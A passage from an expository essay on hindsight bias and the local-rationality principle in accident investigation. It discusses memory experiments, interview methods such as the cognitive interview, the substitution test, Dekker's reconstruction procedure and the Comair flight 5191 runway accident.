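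*Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* repeated the experiment with 300 people and the sugar content of food, this time presenting the mislabelled figures as the longitudes of European cities. Kreis (2025) gives the details in *On the Factors Shaping Numerical Real-World Estimation*. The first column below shows how much closer to the truth people's recalled guesses were than their original guesses. The second shows how much closer their estimates for new foods were.

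| What people saw after guessing | Recalled guesses | Estimates for new foods |
|---|---|---|
| True values for the same foods | 2.9 g closer | 6.6 g closer |
| True values for other foods | 2.3 g closer | 3.7 g closer |
| The same numbers, labelled as longitudes | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| An unrelated text | No reliable change | No reliable change |

These averages leave out the guesses that people reproduced exactly. The two groups that had learned about sugar reproduced somewhat fewer of their guesses exactly (35% and 33%) than the other two groups (about 40% each), which fits the idea that new knowledge also makes the old answer harder to remember.

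So updating seems to be one cause of the bias, but it isn't the only cause. If people simply judged the food again, their recalled guesses should have improved as much as their new estimates did, but Kreis points out that they improved less. A subtler form of anchoring also remains a possible explanation, since someone who has just read how much sugar a plum contains might use that figure as a starting point for a kiwi.

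The second row of the table matters most for investigators. Those people never learned the answer to the question they were trying to remember, but their memories still shifted. If the same holds for accidents, a technical briefing on how often a type of valve sticks could change an operator's recollection, even if the briefing did not mention the accident. However, remembering an accident is very different from remembering an estimate of grams of sugar, and these experiments did not test whether the effect carries over.

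### When the outcome is bad and one's own

The students who predicted Nixon's travels had nothing at stake, and the CIA chapter takes results like theirs as evidence that the bias does not depend on self-interest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham likewise thought, based on the pattern across their pooled studies, that the main cause was more likely to be thinking than motives. But having something at stake does change what people say.

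In *I couldn't have seen it coming*, Mark, Boburka and colleagues (2003) had two players choose hypothetical stocks in a game. One player's stock then rose or fell sharply. Players who suffered an extreme loss called it less foreseeable than their opponent or an observer did. After other outcomes, the three groups' judgments did not differ. The losing players' response is a small-scale version of the claim that "nobody could have known", and it appeared even though the money was imaginary.

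Pezzo and Beckstead (2008), in *The Effects of Disappointment on Hindsight Bias for Real-World Outcomes*, applied the memory design to events in people's own lives. They asked 153 students how likely each of 30 events was to happen to them in the next two months, and later asked them to recall their answers. Among the events that did happen, the bias was smaller for bad ones and larger for ones the students thought they could control. An accident is a bad event, which suggests a smaller bias, but the operator usually had some control over it, which suggests a larger one.

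Temperament may matter too. *Negative Outcomes Spur the Depressed to Say ‘I Saw It Coming’*, from the Association for Psychological Science, summarises a study in which people with few depressive symptoms rated bad outcomes as hardly foreseeable and not inevitable, whereas depressed people tended to claim they had foreseen them. Two nurses with the same information could therefore give an investigator opposite accounts of how obvious the danger had been.

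The effect of surprise depends on whether the outcome fits what else people know. Bernstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which readers learned who had won a fictional battle between Hutu and Tutsi forces, then judged how likely that result would have seemed to somebody who did not know it. Readers showed hindsight bias if they also read that the winners had better discipline. They showed none if they instead read an irrelevant fact, such as the direction in which one side marched. When the better-disciplined side had lost, the bias reversed. Similarly, an operator whose gauges all read normal might call the accident unforeseeable at first, then foreseeable once an engineer has supplied a cause. An investigator who compares the two statements could mistake the change for lying.

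Some operators do lie. One who says "nobody could have known" may be reporting accurately, may have unknowingly rebuilt the memory in a way that spares him, or may know better and be following a lawyer's advice, and his words alone don't show which. A promise of confidentiality gives people less reason to lie, and Fitts and Jones collected their pilots' accounts anonymously. But confidentiality doesn't prevent sincere distortion. The students in the Nixon study had no reason to lie and still misremembered. Investigators can expect candour from an operator who trusts them, but they still have to check the account.

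Notes, radio calls and log entries made before the outcome are the best check on an operator's memory. It is less clear whether making such a record also protects the memory of the person who made it. Kreis cites a finding that people show less hindsight bias if they spelled out their reasons when they made the original judgment. Blank, Bernstein and colleagues, in *Preregistration and hindsight bias*, looked at scientists who had registered their predictions before a study, and found no connection between registering and hindsight bias. According to Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, the sample was 351 people presenting conference posters, and the correlation between registering and finding the results expected was −0.01. This is a weak test of whether records protect memory, because people can feel that a result was expected without misremembering what they predicted.

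### Interviewing for the earlier state of mind

The psychologists Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman developed the cognitive interview in the 1980s for witnesses to crimes. The interviewer begins by putting the witness at ease and explaining that the witness will do most of the talking. The interviewer then asks the witness to picture the place, the noise, what they were doing and how they felt. Next, the witness tells the whole story without interruption, including details that seem trivial. The interviewer asks questions only after that, starting with open ones about things the witness has already mentioned. Some versions finish by asking for the events in reverse order or from another person's position. Taking another person's position is poorly suited to accident work, because it invites operators to infer what somebody else could have seen.

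The free account comes first because questions can add to a memory. In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer, in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed students a film of a car crash. They asked some students how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and asked others the same question with the word "hit". A week later, 16 of the 50 students who had heard "smashed" remembered broken glass that wasn't in the film, compared with 7 of the 50 who had heard "hit".

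Replaying recorded data can also distort an operator's memory. An alarm log lists every alarm with its time, including those the operator never noticed, and after reading it the operator may no longer be able to tell which ones they noticed at the time. But a recording can also remind the operator of something real they had forgotten, so it is worth playing later, provided the interviewer notes which details the operator gave only after it was played.

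The critical decision method, which Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Donald MacGregor described in 1989, came out of research on fire commanders. It too starts with an uninterrupted account. The interviewer then draws up a timeline for the operator to correct, and they mark the points where the operator's understanding changed or another action was possible. For each point, the interviewer asks set questions about what the operator was seeing and hearing, what they expected to happen next, and what they were trying to achieve. "What if" questions come last because they can introduce possibilities that the operator never considered at the time.

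Trials of the cognitive interview are encouraging but limited. Köhnken, Milne and colleagues (1999), in *The Cognitive Interview*, pooled 55 comparisons with other interviews. The cognitive interview produced many more correct details (*d* = 0.87) and slightly more wrong ones (*d* = 0.28). The share of correct details was about the same, at 85% for the cognitive interview and 82% for the others. These trials tested memory for events, such as what a robber wore, but did not test whether people could recall what they had expected to happen next.

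In 1993, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter used the critical decision method with neonatal intensive care nurses, who described how they had recognised infections in premature babies. More than a third of the signs they named were missing from the medical literature. The method evidently brings out knowledge that experts do not otherwise put into words, but when the nurses described these cases, they knew which babies had turned out to be ill.

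A direct test would record operators' expectations during a simulator session, tell them how it ended and then compare interview methods. This would adapt the Nixon study to a control room. Outside the laboratory, nobody can question a copy of the operator that has not heard the outcome, though investigators can do something like this with AI models. As a simpler aid, the CIA chapter suggests asking whether the opposite outcome would have been a surprise. It says this may help but presents no trial to support it.

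An invented example shows how an interviewer might use these methods. A tank at a chemical plant has overflowed. The high-level alarm sounded at 02:14, and the operator, Ana, closed the inlet valve at 02:31. She begins by saying, "I should have noticed the alarm." Without agreeing or reassuring her, the interviewer asks her to go back to two o'clock, picture the desk and what she was busy with, and tell him everything from there.

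Ana says a pump had been tripping all night, and she was on the phone with the technician checking it when a tone sounded. "I thought, there goes the pump again." She had heard the tank's alarm and taken it for the pump's. When the interviewer asks why, she says the pump had already set off the same tone three times. She knew from her training that the tank used that tone too, but she did not think of it during the call, a common failure that researchers call inert knowledge. She believed the tank was still filling and had about an hour to go, until the technician said the floor was wet. The interviewer asks whether she would remember the tone if the tank had not overflowed, and she thinks probably not.

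He now has several statements to check against the phone record and the alarm log, so he shows her the log for the first time. It shows that the pump tripped twice, not three times, and that a red line appeared on her second screen at 02:14. "Then I must have seen it," Ana says. The interviewer records this as a conclusion she drew from the log.

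## The local-rationality principle

Ana, the invented tank operator, left the inlet valve open after the alarm because she mistook it for a pump fault alarm and thought the tank would take another hour to fill. Anyone who believed those things would probably have left the valve open too. The local-rationality principle applies this kind of explanation to accidents in general, on the grounds that people do what is reasonable given their goals, knowledge and focus of attention at the time. Its supporters sometimes present it as a fact about people and sometimes as advice to investigators. It can also look like a truism, because an investigator can always reply that an action must have made sense to the person, or they would not have done it.

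### From economics to accident research

Economists in the mid-twentieth century often assumed that people compare all their options and choose the best. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, thought this impossible because real problems are far larger than the mind's capacity to solve them. In practice, people search for a while and settle for something good enough. This idea is called bounded rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the term now covers a wide range of theories that depart from perfect rationality.

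Simon also distinguished "substantive" from "procedural" rationality, using the problem of finding the best diet. Substantive rationality concerns the diet a person ends up with, while procedural rationality concerns how the person looked for it. A shopper with ten minutes and no calculator can search sensibly and still buy the wrong groceries. Local rationality is closer to the procedural kind, since a bad result does not show that the person followed a bad process.

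The philosopher Karl Popper came to a similar idea from the social sciences. In *The Rationality Principle* (1967), he compared a social scientist's model with a model of the sun, earth and moon. The astronomical model can show how eclipses happen, but it needs Newton's laws to make it move. For a model of a social situation, Popper thought it enough to assume that people act appropriately to their situation, which includes their aims and what they know. Explaining what people do is then mostly a matter of describing their situation. He considered an objection based on Churchill's remark that wars are not won but only lost, which seems to describe a competition in incompetence. Popper answered that bad commanders misread the situation, but their orders usually fit the situation as they saw it.

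Allen Newell, a computer scientist who had worked with Simon, stated the idea most simply in *The Knowledge Level* (1981): if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. He meant this to describe computer systems as well as people, and he admitted that it often does not determine what an agent will do. His example was Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", in which a man must open one of two doors. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a woman he will have to marry. The princess who loves him knows which is which and signals to him, and he goes to the door she has chosen. The story ends without revealing what was behind it, and a complete list of what the princess knew and wanted would not tell a reader whether she chose the tiger or her rival.

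Woods and several colleagues applied these ideas to accidents in a 1994 book, under the name "local rationality". Woods and Cook restated the principle five years later, writing that an operator's behaviour can be rational, "though possibly erroneous", given the operator's own knowledge, mindset and goals. They explicitly deny that "rational" means consistent with outside standards such as policies and procedures. The word does not imply careful deliberation either, since operators often settle a dilemma by routine without noticing it. Nor does it mean open-minded. Popper used "rational" in a separate sense for people who are ready to correct their beliefs, and thought that someone without that readiness could still act in keeping with a badly mistaken view.

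Tom Geraghty, in *Local Rationality*, a recent guide for practitioners, goes further than Simon and drops the idea of full rationality. In his account, there is no correct decision for an investigator to find, only decisions that made sense locally. That seems too strong, because Ana had a better option at 02:14, which was to close the valve. An investigator can say so, and the plant can plan for it, while accepting that she had little reason to see that option at the time.

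### Knowledge, mindset and goals

Woods and Cook sort the limits on an operator into three groups: the knowledge the operator applies, the operator's mindset, and conflicting goals.

Knowledge can be missing, wrong or too simple, as when an operator treats a changing process as if it stood still. Simplifying is often sensible, and Woods and Cook cite experiments in which simplified methods led to more correct choices when time was short. Inert knowledge, like Ana's knowledge of the shared tone, is harder to spot after the event because the operator can still state the relevant fact in an examination. In a 1994 study of cockpit automation, Sarter and Woods found pilots who could recite the relevant facts in the debriefing but had been unable to apply them in flight. Recall may depend on a pattern of cues that is not always present, or on having time to take the cues in. A training record showing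 that an operator once learned something is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge was available at the time. Woods and Cook conclude that people should practise using knowledge in the conditions where they will need it.

Mindset covers what a person is attending to and expecting, and how this shifts. Expectations direct attention, and sudden changes in the surroundings capture it. In 1992, Cook and colleagues described an incident during heart surgery that shows how a wrong expectation can take hold. The team started an infusion device to deliver a drug that would lower the patient's high blood pressure. Someone had assembled the device so that the drug could run freely, but a closed valve further down the tube was holding it back. The device detected no drops and sounded an alarm. A physician found the closed valve and opened it, and the drug poured into the patient in a continuous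 stream. A stream has no separate drops, so the device sounded the same alarm, which seemed to mean that nothing was flowing.

By then the blood pressure was falling, and the physician switched the device off, which cut the power but left the drug running. When the team looked for the cause of the low pressure, they saw that the device was off and ruled it out. A metal shield hid the emptying bag. Meanwhile, they treated the low pressure with the right drugs, and the patient came to no harm. They knew that the drug in the device lowers blood pressure, but they misunderstood the device, and every signal it gave them supported that misunderstanding.

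Conflicting goals played a large part in the crash of an airliner at Dryden, Ontario, in 1989. According to Woods and Cook, the flight could carry all the waiting passengers or enough fuel to reach its destination, but not both. The captain decided to leave passengers behind, but the airline overruled him and had him carry less fuel and refuel at Dryden. The aircraft's auxiliary power unit was out of order and Dryden had no equipment for restarting jet engines, so the crew had to keep the engines running on the ground. Freezing rain began, and the rules forbade de-icing with an engine running. If the captain stayed, he would strand a full aircraft, cost the airline money and possibly face sanctions. After several delays he tried to take off, and the aircraft crashed because of ice on its wings.

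The first reaction was to blame the captain, who seemed to have ignored an obvious threat. The official inquiry took four volumes to describe how decisions by the airline, its parent company and the regulator had put him in this position. But he died in the crash, so nobody could ask him how he had weighed these pressures. The inquiry could establish that he had strong reasons to leave, but it could only infer whether those reasons moved him, and whether he noticed the ice and judged it tolerable or did not notice it at all.

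### The argument for the principle

The argument for local rationality is roughly that people act on their goals and knowledge, and that what they know, attend to and want at any moment is limited. So every action, however bad it looks afterwards, was reasonable under some description of the situation.

People clearly reason under limits. Nobody can consider every alternative, evidence arrives late and mixed with noise, and time pressure forces people to act before all of it is in. These limits show that people who reason well can end up doing the wrong thing, but not that everyone who did the wrong thing reasoned well. A tired technician with the right readings in front of him can simply subtract wrongly. One could say he did as well as anyone with his limited capacity to calculate could, but if the description of the situation may include any defect in the person's reasoning, the word "reasonable"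 no longer distinguishes good reasoning from bad.

People usually act on their goals and knowledge, which is why we can make sense of one another. But because they don't always do so, this general claim can't support a conclusion about each action.

The conclusion as it stands is also too easy to satisfy. With enough imagination, someone can find beliefs and goals that would make any action reasonable. A man who pours petrol on a fire is acting sensibly if he believes it is water, but that doesn't show that he believed it. The conclusion should be that the action was reasonable given the beliefs and goals the person actually had at the time. That claim can be wrong, and an investigator needs evidence for it besides the action itself. In Ana's case, the strongest support for her explanation is the evidence that the pump had been tripping and that she was on the phone about it. Without that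 evidence, "she took the tone for the pump's" would be only a guess that happens to excuse her.

### Hard cases

The pilots who raised their wheels on the runway when they meant to move the flaps are a problem for the principle. Their intention was reasonable, but nothing they knew made raising the wheels a good idea. Psychologists call this kind of error a slip. In one common type, a familiar routine replaces the intended one, as when a driver sets out for the shops on a Saturday and ends up on the road to work. Woods and Cook treat slips as a separate area of research and use local rationality to explain how people form intentions. This restriction is sensible, but practitioners' statements of the principle tend to omit it. Since raising the wheels did not make sense to the pilots, asking them why it did is less useful than asking, as Chapanis did, what made the wrong lever easy to grasp.

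The local-rationality principle explains most knowing violations of rules well. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the managers of another nuclear plant ordered staff to follow every written procedure word for word. Larry Hirschhorn, who studied the plant, found that the procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradicted each other. Strict compliance could leave a job badly done, and waiting for permission to deviate held up the work. Staff had good reason to break the rules, and they did so knowingly but quietly. One described this as doing what the boss wanted rather than what the boss said.

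Bad reasons fit the principle as well as good ones do. GAIN, an international network for sharing aviation safety information, reproduces a chart by Patrick Hudson that sorts violations by what the violator might be thinking. Some people break a rule because everyone there does, and others because nobody could follow it and finish the job. Some think they are helping the company, some want to save themselves trouble, and a few intend to do it their own way. All of them are acting on their goals and knowledge. The principle can therefore explain why a nurse skipped a check, but it doesn't distinguish a nurse who did so to reach a dying patient from one who did so to go home early. Deciding what either nurse should answer for requires another standard.

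Fixation despite repeated warnings is less straightforward. Woods and Cook use the term "fixation" only when the behaviour persists over time despite cues that could have prompted a change of mind. The first assessment usually fits the early evidence. Some problems encourage the error because strong early cues point to a plausible but wrong answer, while the cues to the right one are later and weaker. In 1990, De Keyser and Woods described several patterns. Some operators try many explanations but never the correct one, some keep repeating one action or checking one display without making progress, and others explain away every sign that anything is wrong.

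Ignoring a warning can be reasonable. Suppose an operator hears a tone and thinks there is a 95% chance that it comes from a faulty pump and a 5% chance that it comes from the tank. The odds on the tank are then 1 to 19, and they double with each later sign of trouble that is twice as likely if the tank is the source. The tank's probability is about 10% after one sign, 30% after three and 63% after five. An operator who still blames the pump after one sign is right that it is the more likely source. An operator who has noticed all five signs and still blames the pump is being unreasonable given his own beliefs. If checking the tank takes a minute and an overflow could kill someone, he should have checked well before the fifth sign. This calculation assumes that the signs are independent, so five signs from one broken sensor count as only one.

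The principle can account for each thing a fixated operator did, given what he thought was happening, but not for why he went on thinking it. To explain that, an investigator needs an account of attention. Two reasonable explanations are that people have to discount some alarms when false ones are frequent, and that an operator who reconsiders everything at every signal never forms a coherent picture. Woods and Cook report that it usually takes someone new to the situation to break a fixation, which suggests that the evidence was available and that the operator's mindset kept him from using it. Calling the whole episode "locally rational" would hide the mindset's effect.

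Impairment is a harder case because it weakens the connection between a person's beliefs and actions. Alcohol, exhaustion or lack of oxygen can also cause false beliefs, but the principle can account for those. Popper thought that even a madman's actions become intelligible once we know his convictions. However, a drunk driver who sees the red light, wants to stop and brakes two seconds late has no belief that would make braking late a good idea. Investigators can still apply the principle to decisions made before the impairment set in. They may be able to explain why a nurse agreed to a second shift in a row, even if nothing sensible explains why she misread a dose at the end of it.

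Sabotage makes sense to the person who commits it. Geraghty discusses Harold Shipman, the English family doctor who murdered patients over many years. Given what Shipman wanted and knew, the fatal injections served his purpose. His case therefore fits the principle if it is understood as Newell's bare rule, that people use their knowledge to pursue their goals. But investigators usually add an unstated assumption that the operator wanted the work to go well, which is false here. If they take this for granted, they may look for flaws in record-keeping and drug storage and miss a killer. The assumption is right in the great majority of accidents, so the rare murderer can rely on investigators to make it. Geraghty concludes that they have to examine intent rather than assume it.

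### Whether the principle can be false

Geraghty's guide advises that when an action looks irrational, this is a sign that we are judging it from the wrong vantage point. This is a useful reminder to look again, but treating it as a general truth makes the principle impossible to disprove. Finding a reason for the action would confirm the principle, but failing to find one would never count against it, because the investigator could always be said to have looked from the wrong vantage point.

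This is the tautology reading, and Newell's definitions come close to it. He defines knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that the principle yields the agent's behaviour. Under that definition, even the slip can count as rational, because an observer can say that the pilot who raised the wheels "knew" that the lever in his hand worked the flaps. If the only evidence for this belief is that he moved the lever, the explanation is circular.

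Newell's definition has some content, because an observer who ascribes a belief to someone can use it to predict what else that person will do. An explanation of this kind can be tested only against a series of actions. If Ana thought the tone was the pump's alarm because the pump had been tripping all night, then operators should respond faster to the same tone on nights when the pump is quiet. Investigators could check this in the plant's alarm log.

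Dekker, in *A new Just Culture algorithm*, treats the principle as an empirical finding, writing that human factors research in the 1940s showed that people's actions and assessments make sense once we understand critical features of their work, and that actions are systematically connected to tools and tasks. As a law about all actions, the principle is false. Popper, who thought his own version was false, gives the example of a flustered driver trying desperately to park where there is no space. The principle may well be true of most actions in accidents, but confirming this would require taking a fair sample of accidents and counting the actions for which investigators could, and could not, find independent evidence of a reason.

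The research from the 1940s supports only part of Dekker's claim. Pilots' confusion of the flap and wheel controls clearly shows that errors depend on the design of tools. But this was a slip, and slips don't make sense even to the pilot at the time. The pilots who misread the altimeter by 1,000 feet are better evidence for the claim, because they acted sensibly given the height they thought they were at. Overall, the 1940s studies do much more to show that errors have causes in the surroundings than to show that the person had a reason for acting as they did.

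The principle is most defensible when read as a rule for how to investigate. SKYbrary's *Local Rationality*, a page from an online aviation safety library, says an analysis should start by accepting that the decision made sense to the person who made it, even when somebody deliberately cut corners. Since such a rule is neither true nor false, one can only ask whether investigators who follow it learn more than those who don't.

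Popper's defence of his principle is mostly a defence of such a rule. He says that when an explanation fails a test, we should blame our description of the situation and keep the principle. We already know that the principle is not strictly true, so we learn very little by blaming it and can learn much more by finding a mistake in the description. Giving up the principle would also let us explain people's behaviour almost any way we liked. Suppose an investigator believes that Ana never heard the alarm, and then finds that she mentioned a tone on the phone. He could conclude that she heard it and irrationally ignored it, which would end his inquiry. But if he concludes that his description was wrong and asks what she took the tone to be, he finds out about the pump.

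Popper denied that this made the principle a tautology, on the grounds that a tautology is true and his principle is false, though a good approximation. This reply does not fully work, because he states the principle in two ways. In one version, people act appropriately to their situation, which the flustered driver shows to be false. In the other, they act appropriately to the situation as they see it, and a defender can always protect this version by supposing that the driver saw it strangely. Spiro Latsis complained in 1983 that Popper's account of the principle's status was obscure, noting that Popper calls it "almost empty" and "clearly false", among other things.

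Investigators who use the principle as a rule of method also need to stop looking for a rationale at some point. If an investigator has checked the records, interviewed the operator and considered the obvious pressures, and the action still makes no sense, then a slip, an impairment or a hidden motive becomes the better explanation. The principle does not specify when that point has been reached.

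### The substitution test

One way to make the principle concrete is to ask what comparable operators would have done in the same situation. If the situation made the action reasonable, they should often have done the same. Neil Johnston, an Aer Lingus training captain and human factors specialist, proposed a test based on this idea in 1995. SKYbrary's *Consequences 7* describes it as a thought experiment. Those judging the action imagine replacing the person with someone from the same work area who has similar qualifications and experience. They then ask whether the replacement would probably have behaved any differently, given how events unfolded and how they looked in real time. If the replacement would probably have behaved the same way, blaming the individual serves no purpose.

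Health services use the test too. A form released by EPUT, a mental health trust in Essex, asks whether others in the same peer group would behave the same way in similar circumstances. It also asks whether the person missed training that colleagues received and whether senior staff failed to supervise. NHS Wales' *a guide to a just culture* lists deliberate harm, health and foresight before the substitution test. GAIN reproduces a similar decision tree by the psychologist James Reason, which covers sabotage, unauthorised substances and knowing violations before the test. People who use the test have therefore already removed most of the hard cases before they apply it.

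The test can count against the operator, which is its advantage over assuming "it must have made sense". If nearly all comparable operators would have closed the valve, the investigator's description of the situation is missing something, perhaps about the operator, such as poor training, or perhaps an undiscovered fact about that night.

But the test measures how common an action is, which can differ from how reasonable it is. A whole crew may have got used to skipping a check that each of them knows is important, or one operator may have had good reason to act unusually because they knew something the others did not.

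The result of the test depends on how the question is worded. SKYbrary gives a variant in which the judges ask the person's peers whether they could be *sure* that they would not have done something similar. Suppose that one in five comparable operators would have made Ana's mistake. She fails under Johnston's question, because a replacement would probably have acted differently, but she passes under the variant, because no honest colleague with a one-in-five chance of making the mistake could be sure of avoiding it. SKYbrary treats the variant as another form of the same test, although the variant is far more lenient.

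However, the people who answer usually know about the accident, which tends to make their judgments harsher. Johnston's wording directs them to the events as they looked in real time, but people are bad at following that kind of instruction. Jurors in negligence cases have a similar task, because they are supposed to judge a defendant's conduct by what the defendant knew before the injury (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995). Kamin and Rachlinski gave people a case in which a city had to decide whether to pay for drawbridge attendants over the winter as a precaution against a flood. *When A Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023), an article for defence lawyers, reports that 24% of those who judged in advance wanted the attendants, compared with 56.9% of those who knew that a flood had followed. Jury instructions written to counter hindsight bias did not remove it. Colleagues are susceptible too, since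 the anaesthesiologists in Caplan's study rated the same care more harshly when the injury was permanent.

The investigator would do better to put the question to peers who do not know how the case ended. The investigator could describe the situation up to the moment of decision, including its distractions, and ask what they would do next, or run it in a simulator and watch. Ten peers are too few to show that the mistake was rare, because even if none of them repeats it, the true share of operators who would make it could still be as high as about 26% (at the usual 95% confidence level).

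People in a simulator also know that something is about to happen. In 2009 both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 failed after a bird strike, and the captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed the aircraft on the Hudson River. Geraghty recounts that simulated flights reached LaGuardia airport when the pilots turned back immediately, but crashed when the investigators added a realistic 35-second delay for making a decision. Without the delay, the simulator pilots had the same aircraft at the same height as Sullenberger, but did not have to spend time working out what had gone wrong.

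## How investigators reconstruct a decision and how the outcome misleads them

An investigator who can pause and replay a cockpit recording has an even larger advantage over the crew than the simulator pilots had over Sullenberger. To see why a decision made sense at the time, the investigator has to set that advantage aside, which takes a method as well as good intentions.

### What reviewers take for granted

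Woods and Cook describe three assumptions that reviewers make once they know how an event ended. One is that knowledge a person has shown on one occasion is available on every occasion. A reviewer of Ana's overflow would see from her training record that she had learned that the pump and the tank share a tone, and conclude that she must have considered the tank. Reviewers also assume that if data were physically present, the operator noticed and understood them. According to Woods and Cook, many accident reports state that all the relevant data were there for the operators to see.

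Reviewers know which goal turned out to matter most, so they also assume that it was obviously the most important one beforehand. If a surgical team goes ahead despite a faint warning sign and the patient is harmed as a result, it seems clear to reviewers that the team should have stopped to investigate. They may never mention the team's reasons for going ahead.

These assumptions are sometimes true, but a training record or an alarm log doesn't prove what was in someone's mind. Reviewers who believe that the operator had the knowledge, saw the data and understood the priorities are left with little explanation except lack of effort. Woods and Cook say that these reviewers then blame a lack of effort and prescribe exhortation and punishment. If the real problem was a conflict between goals, such remedies can make it worse.

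### How a record turns into a story

Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, describes how investigators use evidence. One of his examples is American Airlines flight 965, which hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. The Colombian investigators thought the crew had been in a hurry. They pointed out that the captain had asked to keep the speed up in the descent, and that about ten minutes later, when the controller offered a different runway, the first officer said they would "have to scramble to get down".

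Dekker objects that the investigators collected such fragments from more than half an hour of flying and left out what happened in between. Each remark had its own background and may have had nothing to do with the others. Once the investigators had settled on haste, they looked for signs of it, and made a complicated half hour look like a simple progression from a late departure to a crash into a mountain. He calls the results tautologies, which goes too far, because "scramble" is fairly direct evidence that the first officer felt short of time at that moment. But it doesn't show that the crew was rushing throughout the flight. To show that, the investigators would have had to look for and report moments when the crew took their time as well.

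Investigators also list what people could have done. After a crash at Charlotte, North Carolina, in 1994, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) wrote that the aircraft could have overcome the windshear if the pilots had held the nose 15 degrees up, set a particular thrust and retracted the landing gear on schedule. This may help people who train pilots, but it does not explain what these pilots did. A list of such statements also makes the flight look like a series of choices that the crew got wrong. Dekker thinks the people involved often saw no choice to make and were simply carrying on with what they were doing.

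Finally, investigators compare what people did with rules and cues found afterwards. When no written rule fits, they can always appeal to "good airmanship". The manufacturer of the aircraft that crashed near Cali listed the displays that would have told the crew they were turning left, including a curved path on the map and a bank angle of about 16 degrees. Dekker replies that data can be available without being observable to someone busy with several other tasks. He adds that practice nearly always differs from written procedures, even on uneventful days, so finding a difference after an accident explains little.

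Dekker chose these examples to make his point, so they cannot show how common the habits are. More systematic evidence comes from Wikipedia, which keeps every earlier version of an article, so researchers can compare what people wrote before and after an event. *Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias* (Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues, 2019) cites a study that found hindsight bias in Wikipedia articles about disasters but not in those about elections or any other kind of event. The University of Münster's project description, *Reception and production of scientific information in Wikipedia*, proposes that hindsight bias makes conflicting evidence easier to handle by focusing people on information that fits the outcome, and reports support for this among both readers and writers of web pages. *What Determines Hindsight Bias in Written Work* (Meuer, Nestler and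 Oeberst, 2023) examines the causes of the bias in written accounts through one field study and three experiments built around Wikipedia.

The finding about disasters is narrow, but accident investigators write about disasters. It is also a little surprising, because Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for bad outcomes than for neutral ones. The results may differ because they pooled individuals' judgments, whereas an article on a disaster combines all the causal explanations from inquiries and newspapers.

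Wikipedia's volunteers are not accident investigators, and there is little research on actual investigators. Woods and Cook noted that data on how stakeholders react to failure were limited. The closest experiment to a study of investigators is probably still Caplan and colleagues' study of anaesthesiologists.

### Dekker's procedure

To counter these habits, Dekker proposes five steps.

1. Write down what happened in order, in the language of the work. "The captain changed the radar range from 40 to 80 miles" belongs here, but "the captain lost situation awareness" does not. The record should include moments when people's behaviour shifted, things they did to the process, and things the process did by itself, such as sounding an alarm.
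2. Divide a long sequence into episodes, at points where somebody's assessment or the state of the process changed. Investigators also have to choose where to begin, and should explain the choice.
3. Find out how the world looked in each episode. This means lining up the recorded data with the events, so that anyone can see what the instruments showed when a person spoke or acted.
4. Work out the people's goals, their focus of attention and the knowledge active in their minds. Useful clues are what people normally do at that stage, what their colleagues were doing, and how the organisation had reacted to similar situations before. The answers help to separate the data people could have noticed from the data that were merely present.
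5. Describe the same events again in psychological terms, and link each term to particular evidence from the first step. This lets investigators compare accidents in different fields, such as a misread dial in a cockpit and one in a hospital.

Dekker thinks investigations often stop at the third step, with graphs of the recorded data in an appendix, or skip from the raw record to the fifth step. An investigator who writes "loss of situation awareness" on the first page is giving a conclusion instead of evidence.

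The procedure slows investigators down, but they still know the outcome. Dekker suggests starting with the first decision or action close to the accident that, in their view, set events in motion. They could not identify that starting point without knowing how events ended.

### Lexington, 2006: what the crew missed

Comair flight 5191 was due to leave Lexington, Kentucky, for Atlanta on 27 August 2006, about an hour before sunrise. The controller told the crew to taxi to runway 22, which was 7,003 feet long. To get there they had to cross the end of runway 26, which was half that length, had no working lights, and served mainly private aircraft in daylight. The crew stopped at runway 26, turned onto it and tried to take off. They needed 3,744 feet to reach the speed for lifting the nose, but had only 3,501 feet. The aircraft ran off the end, hit trees and burned. Of the 50 people on board,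 only the first officer survived.

The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), summarises the NTSB's investigation in an accident library. From the FAA's *Bombardier CL-600-2B19*, someone working backwards from the crash could describe the pilots' mistake like this:

- They had named runway 22 several times in their briefing, and knew that the taxi was short.
- For about a minute of the taxi they chatted about things unrelated to the flight, which the rules forbid.
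- They stopped at the line before runway 26 for 50 seconds and did not notice the sign bearing its number.
- They also missed the 26 painted on the runway, the lights of their taxiway continuing on the far side, and the sign for runway 22 in the distance.
- They had set a heading marker on their displays to 227 degrees, for runway 22, and then lined up on 266.
- They turned onto a runway with markings half as wide as those on runway 22.
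- During the takeoff the first officer said it was "weird with no lights". The captain said "Yeah", and they carried on.

The coded findings in the NTSB's database describe the flight crew's part even more bluntly, as "wrong runway – inattentive" and "wrong runway – not detected". A column in Plane & Pilot retells the accident through questions beginning "What if".

Every item on the list is accurate, and together they make the crew look almost wilfully blind. At the public meeting in July 2007, Board member Deborah Hersman said that "their heads just weren't in the game here", CBS News reported. Woods and Cook predict that people will blame errors on a lack of effort, as she did here, although she immediately went on to ask what had made the mistake possible.

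### The same taxi from the cockpit

The pilots' union ALPA took part in the investigation and had an interest in how it ended. In its submission to the Board, it cited Dekker and tried to reconstruct the crew's local rationality. It divided the half hour of cockpit recording into seven segments and asked what the pilots knew, saw and were doing in each.

The captain had arrived the day before as a passenger and had last flown into Lexington in June. The first officer had landed on runway 22 at 1:40 the previous morning, when many of the lights along its right side were out. In the briefing he told the captain that "lights are out all over the place". So both pilots had reason to expect a badly lit runway, although its edge lights were working again by then.

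A week earlier, the airport had reopened after construction that changed the taxiways. The crew's chart showed the old layout. Jeppesen, the chart's publisher, had received the changes after closing time on a Friday in June, and its software flagged only material that arrived during business hours. The corrections stayed in the system for two months. Since the reopening, the airport's recorded broadcast had warned pilots that part of taxiway A was closed, but that morning's recordings left the warning out.

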